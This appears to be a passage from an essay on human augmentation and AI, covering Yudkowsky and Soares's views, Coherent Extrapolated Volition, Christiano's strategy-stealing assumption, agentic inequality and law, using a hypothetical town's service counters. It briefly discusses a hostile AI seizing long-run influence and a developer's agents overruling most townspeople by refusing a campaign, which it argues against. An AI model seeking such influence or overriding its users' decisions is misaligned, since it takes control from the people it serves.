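Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who called for a halt to the race towards superintelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, don't think augmentation could keep people competitive with AI. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, in the book's online supplement, compares augmented humans to cyborg horses. Someone could in principle build a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car, but not with the technology of 1908, when the Model T appeared.

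Yudkowsky and Soares point out that screens already deliver information to the brain well. To improve on reading, an implant would have to fit new knowledge into a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from understanding how the brain stores these. Even if an implant let someone control ten computers at once, an AI might control a million and work ten thousand times faster. They also worry that partly understanding how the brain works might help AI researchers before it helped anyone build better implants. Pugnet also hopes that AI researchers will learn from brain science, but expects this to make AI safer.

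A person merged with an AI might contribute nothing, even if the merged system, which includes the AI, is at least as capable as the AI alone. A horse strapped to the roof of a car travels as fast as the car, but it doesn't steer. This comparison is convincing for an unrestrained superintelligence, but less so for AI whose abilities a treaty had limited, because whether the person would contribute anything depends on how far ahead the AI is.

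Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless favour augmentation as a way to help solve the alignment problem, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the aims its makers intend. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that today's researchers can't tell a real solution from one that merely sounds good, much as alchemists mistook their theories for knowledge of how to make gold. People slightly more capable than Einstein might learn to notice such errors in themselves. They propose mainly biological enhancement rather than machine augmentation. It would be modest and gradual, and it would need years or decades without a race to build superintelligence.

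They don't expect such people to be hard to trust, because their brains and emotions would be much like everyone else's. They would still choose people who were already visibly altruistic and put them in carefully designed institutions. They also accept that a power grab is a reasonable worry.

Enhanced people may well be harder to align than AI. Humans already have selfish drives, power corrupts some who start out decent, and a clever person can fake good behaviour for years. Developers can stop an AI, restore an earlier version and test it thousands of times under different conditions, but nobody can do this to a person. Finding out how a genetically enhanced child turns out would take about 20 years. Developers can also copy an AI that behaves well, whereas every enhanced person would be different.

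Part of this contrast exists because people have rights. An implant might one day let a government monitor its wearer's thoughts, but few people would accept that for the sake of safety. Variation among people also lowers the chance that most of them are untrustworthy. If an AI has a one-in-ten chance of being untrustworthy, all its copies share that single chance. If ten enhanced people each have an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance that most of them are untrustworthy is about 1 in 7,000. Real people influence and recruit one another, so the true chance would be higher.

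No one has evidence about human minds far beyond the present range, so the comparison remains unsettled. But the doubts about enhanced people also count against merging, because a human component doesn't guarantee that a system will treat other humans well. Not everyone wants to merge, either. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expects many people to live much as before while at least some "plug in". The Nation (2026) reports that he wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI wanted to build tools that "augment and elevate people", not entities that replace them. Cheap tools would help the six people in the town who can't afford augmentation, but not the four who refuse it.

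### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed an aim for a very powerful AI, and the aim would cover people who refuse augmentation as well as those who adopt it. Roughly, the AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that extrapolated his wishes would give him box B.

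The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes largely agreed, and Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier to block agreement than to create it. In the town, the AI might predict that many of the 90 would change their minds if they knew what it was like to need a court and have no agent. All 100 might agree that everyone must be able to reach a court, but disagree about whether this requires a human clerk. The AI would then act on the shared wish and leave the question of the clerk alone. But this isn't neutral, because the town would vote on the clerk and the 90 would win.

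Yudkowsky would start with everyone alive when the process begins, so non-users would count as much as users. The extrapolated wishes of this starting group would determine whether to include anyone else. But the starting date matters a lot if people can modify themselves. If one of the 90 becomes an upload and makes 100 copies of herself just before the process begins, she and her copies will be 101 of the town's 200 people.

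If the AI fixed the list before anyone could copy themselves, later copies would add nothing, but people born later would have to rely on their elders' goodwill. The AI could instead count a person and all her copies as one. That seems fair right after the copying, but much less fair a century later, when the copies have led different lives.

People could also change what they want. Since blocking is easier than agreeing, someone who made herself incapable of compromise might block more than a neighbour who stayed open to persuasion. The AI could extrapolate from her earlier self, but someone augmented since infancy was never an unaugmented adult.

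The AI would estimate people's wishes by imagining that they knew more and thought faster. This is a problem for the four who refuse augmentation, because many augmentations offer just these abilities, so the AI would be imagining them with some of what they turned down. A defender could answer that the AI should ask what a better-informed version of a woman who refused would want for her as she is, and that this version might well respect her refusal. That is a good answer if the AI can separate a change in her knowledge from a change in her values, but nobody knows how to do this reliably.

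Nobody can build such an AI now, and Yudkowsky later said the proposal wasn't a suitable goal for the first advanced AI. Its main lesson for present developers is to leave room for people to change their minds. It also gives developers a reason to consult people who don't use AI when deciding how a model should behave, because a company that surveys only its customers would not hear from the ten.

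### Copying the winners' strategies

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which he set out in 2019, is that for any strategy a hostile AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources could have their own AI do something equivalent. If people controlled 99% of the world's resources at the start, they should end up with about 99% of the influence. Their AI wouldn't need to work out what humanity wants, because people could decide later what to use their influence for.

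The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a winning strategy in games such as noughts and crosses. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself, since an extra mark never hurts.

The same reasoning applies if the most augmented people take the place of the hostile AI. If everyone else had AI that could copy their investments and methods, the most augmented would lose their growth advantage and everyone's share of wealth would stay the same. Competition would no longer make people more unequal, but existing inequality would remain.

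How large the augmented share grows therefore depends on how soon others can copy the leaders. In the earlier example of a 10-point growth advantage, the share would stop growing at 10% if others could copy the leaders after 24 years, and at 50% if copying took 46 years.

Suppose the ten unaugmented people own 2% of the town's wealth. With AI as good as anyone's, they could campaign as skilfully as the 90, but they would still have far less money and only a tenth of the votes. Their AI might do better by offering a deal. The 90 gain £9,000 a year from closure, so the ten could pay them £10,000 to keep the counters open. Each would pay £1,000 to avoid losing £2,000. But the six who couldn't afford augmentation might not have £1,000, and all ten would be paying for something they used to get for free.

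Christiano listed ways the assumption could fail, including that people have bodies to protect and that others can manipulate them. Unaugmented people also have to spend money to live, which limits how closely they can copy someone who reinvests everything. An AI can pursue profit more easily than a good old age, because profit is easier to measure.

The assumption holds only if developers make the AI that serves ordinary people as competitive as AI that seeks power. A company would undermine it by keeping its best system for its own investments, or by building models that are much better at making money than at protecting what their users value. Developers could test for the second problem by giving agents tasks whose aims are hard to measure, such as arranging care that an elderly client would actually like, and asking people to judge the results.

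### Equal access to capable agents

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) addresses the unequal starting positions that strategy-stealing does not change. It defines agentic inequality as the gaps in power and results that could arise because some people have no AI agents, or have fewer or worse ones than others. Access requires being allowed to buy an agent, being able to afford it, understanding its language and knowing how to use it. Quality includes an agent's intelligence, speed and reliability, the databases and services it can reach, and how it tends to behave. For example, an aggressive agent may be good at bargaining but bad at customer service.

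Some argue that agents differ from earlier technologies because someone with many agents is more like the head of a workforce than the owner of a better tool, and because the agents can compete directly with one another. But having more agents doesn't always help, since identical agents increasingly repeat one another's work. Several limited but varied agents can sometimes outperform a single better one, so a poorer user might make up for some of the disadvantage of having lower-quality agents.

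One idea they consider promising is "universal basic agency", which would entitle every citizen to an agent good enough to be useful. They base it on Rawls's idea of primary goods, things that people need whatever else they want from life. A government could provide the agent itself or subsidise private ones.

A guaranteed minimum helps more with some tasks than with others. Suppose each side's chance of winning a dispute equals its agent's capability divided by the combined capability of both agents. A tenant whose agent has a capability of 1 faces a landlord whose agent has 10.

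| Tenant's agent | Landlord's agent | Tenant's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 5, from a public scheme | 10 | 33% |
| 5, from a public scheme | 20, after an upgrade | 20% |

The landlord's upgrade erases much of the tenant's gain. It makes no difference when the tenant uses the same public agent to claim a benefit, because there is no opponent. A minimum standard therefore works well for helping people deal with bureaucracy, but in contests it has to rise as the best agents improve.

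*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses another remedy, a system of credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar capability, like weight classes in boxing. Such a system could work in a market with many buyers and sellers, but a tenant can't choose a landlord with an equally weak agent, and the owner of a strong agent has little reason to give up the advantage. The paper leaves open whether inequality between agents is worse than existing kinds of inequality, and suggests that agents could reduce the power that online platforms have over their users.

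Equal access has an unexpected effect on the dispute about the counters. Suppose the town gives good agents to the six people who couldn't afford them, and closing the counters then saves each of them £100, as it does everyone else.

| | Before equal access | After equal access |
|---|---|---|
| People who gain from closure | 90 | 96 |
| Their total gain | £9,000 | £9,600 |
| People who lose from closure | 10 | 4 |
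| Their total loss | £20,000 | £8,000 |

Closing the counters now saves more than it costs, which it didn't before. The six are much better off, but the four who refuse augmentation have lost most of their allies and their best economic argument for keeping the counters open. Equal access lets people who want augmentation get it, but it can make life harder for people who don't want it.

Agents can fail, and the figures leave out this reason for the 96 to keep a counter. Sharp and colleagues note that people with few alternatives would probably depend most on their agents and suffer most from interruptions. If the public agent stopped working for a week, the six might have no other way to claim their benefits.

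Developers could start by measuring gaps in agent quality and use. Sharp and colleagues suggest comparing free and premium agents on the same tasks, testing agents of different quality against one another, and recording how use varies with income and place. Developers could also tell users when their agent is much weaker than the one it faces, since participants in Anthropic's market mostly didn't notice this disadvantage. Common technical standards would help too, because a cheap agent is of little use if a bank or a government website accepts only expensive ones.

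### What law and politics have to settle

None of these designs determines whether the unaugmented have a right to the counters. In 1960 Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing, people will reach an efficient deal whoever has the legal right, but the right determines who pays. If the ten unaugmented people have a right to the counters, the 90 augmented people would have to offer them at least £20,000 a year to give it up. That is more than the 90 would save, so the counters stay open and the ten pay nothing. Without the right, the ten have to pay at least £9,000 a year to keep them open. AI agents could make such bargains much easier, but they would start from the rights the law had already given each side.

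The right matters even more once only four people refuse augmentation. If they have it, the other 96 can pay each of them £2,000 and still save £1,600 in total. If they don't, the counters close and each of the four loses £2,000. A legislature might also decide that some rights, such as access to a court, shouldn't be for sale.

Limits that one company sets on its own AI are also hard to sustain. If its agents refuse to exploit people without AI, customers who want to drive a harder bargain can switch to a rival whose agents will. A law that applied the same limits to every company would remove that reason to switch, at least within one country. Sharp and colleagues argue that existing law is badly suited to the task because people may lose through many small disadvantages rather than one clear wrong. For example, a tenant who paid slightly too much in every negotiation for ten years might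 have nobody to sue.

Sharp and colleagues warn that a government that guarantees access through a single company could lock the country into that company's products, and that limits on the power of agents could hold back innovation. Governments won't know early on which inequalities will matter, but if they wait to find out, those inequalities may be hard to reverse.

A developer could protect the four directly by making its agents refuse to campaign against the counters. But the developer would then be overruling most of the town on a matter of local taxes and services, and residents who disagreed couldn't vote it out. It would do better to make sure its agents told the 90 honestly how closure would harm their neighbours, and leave the decision to the council and the courts.
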